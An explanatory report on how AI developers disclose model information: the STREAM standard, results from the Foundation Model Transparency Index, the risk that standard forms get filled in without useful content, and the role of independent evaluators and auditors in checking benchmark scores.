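Some details could help an attacker. STREAM lets developers withhold these from the public if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement that it has checked them. But developers can sometimes publish more than they expect. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security or secrecy when they withhold other information.

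The strongest objection to standard formats is that companies will fill them in without saying anything useful. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined inventories of the components and documentation of models on Hugging Face, and found that the description field was often filled in but largely lacked meaningful descriptions. In the Index, almost all of IBM's disclosures copied the layout of the researchers' examples. IBM included real figures, but another company could copy the layout without providing useful information. Reuel and colleagues also worry that developers will present a complete record as proof of a good test.

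A good form therefore asks for statements that a customer can check, such as "answered 412 of 500 Finnish insurance questions correctly".

### Does scrutiny change what companies publish?

The best evidence that standard formats help comes from earlier rounds of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The first round, in 2023, was based on public information. In 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, these companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, including how they enforce their usage policies. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, about half of their points came from newly disclosed information.

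The average score rose from 37 to 58, partly because the new method let companies point out facts the researchers had missed. The new disclosures are stronger evidence than the scores because customers could read them afterward.

The effect depended on the companies' cooperation, and it didn't always last. In 2025 only seven companies submitted reports. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company with business customers. But the three highest scorers that year, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of a model's risks. That can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39. The insurer still has some influence before it signs a contract, and could ask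 every bidder for results by language and the settings used to produce them, and count a refusal against the bidder.

### Independent evaluators and auditors

Even an honest and complete form contains only what the developer believes to be true. Outsiders showed that the public versions of Llama 4 and o3 did worse than the versions behind their headline scores. But independent results are less common for agentic benchmarks, where many companies now need them. In Reuel's database, developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

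Outside evaluators should also meet the standards they ask of developers. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 differed by 14 points between outside organisations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the context of use it should inform, and to document their metrics, data and procedures. If evaluators followed the advice on context, an insurer could see that a test was meant to inform programmers and give its score less weight.

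Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had made a voluntary commitment to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so they must choose auditors before they know exactly what standards will apply.

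The reported terms don't require these auditors to check ordinary benchmark scores or statements of intended use. The companies could add that work with little extra effort. Suppose a release document contains 100 scores, and ten of them are wrong or come from a different configuration than the one named. An auditor who compared 20 randomly chosen scores with the original test records would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The auditor could then publish which scores it checked and what it found, without revealing any test questions.
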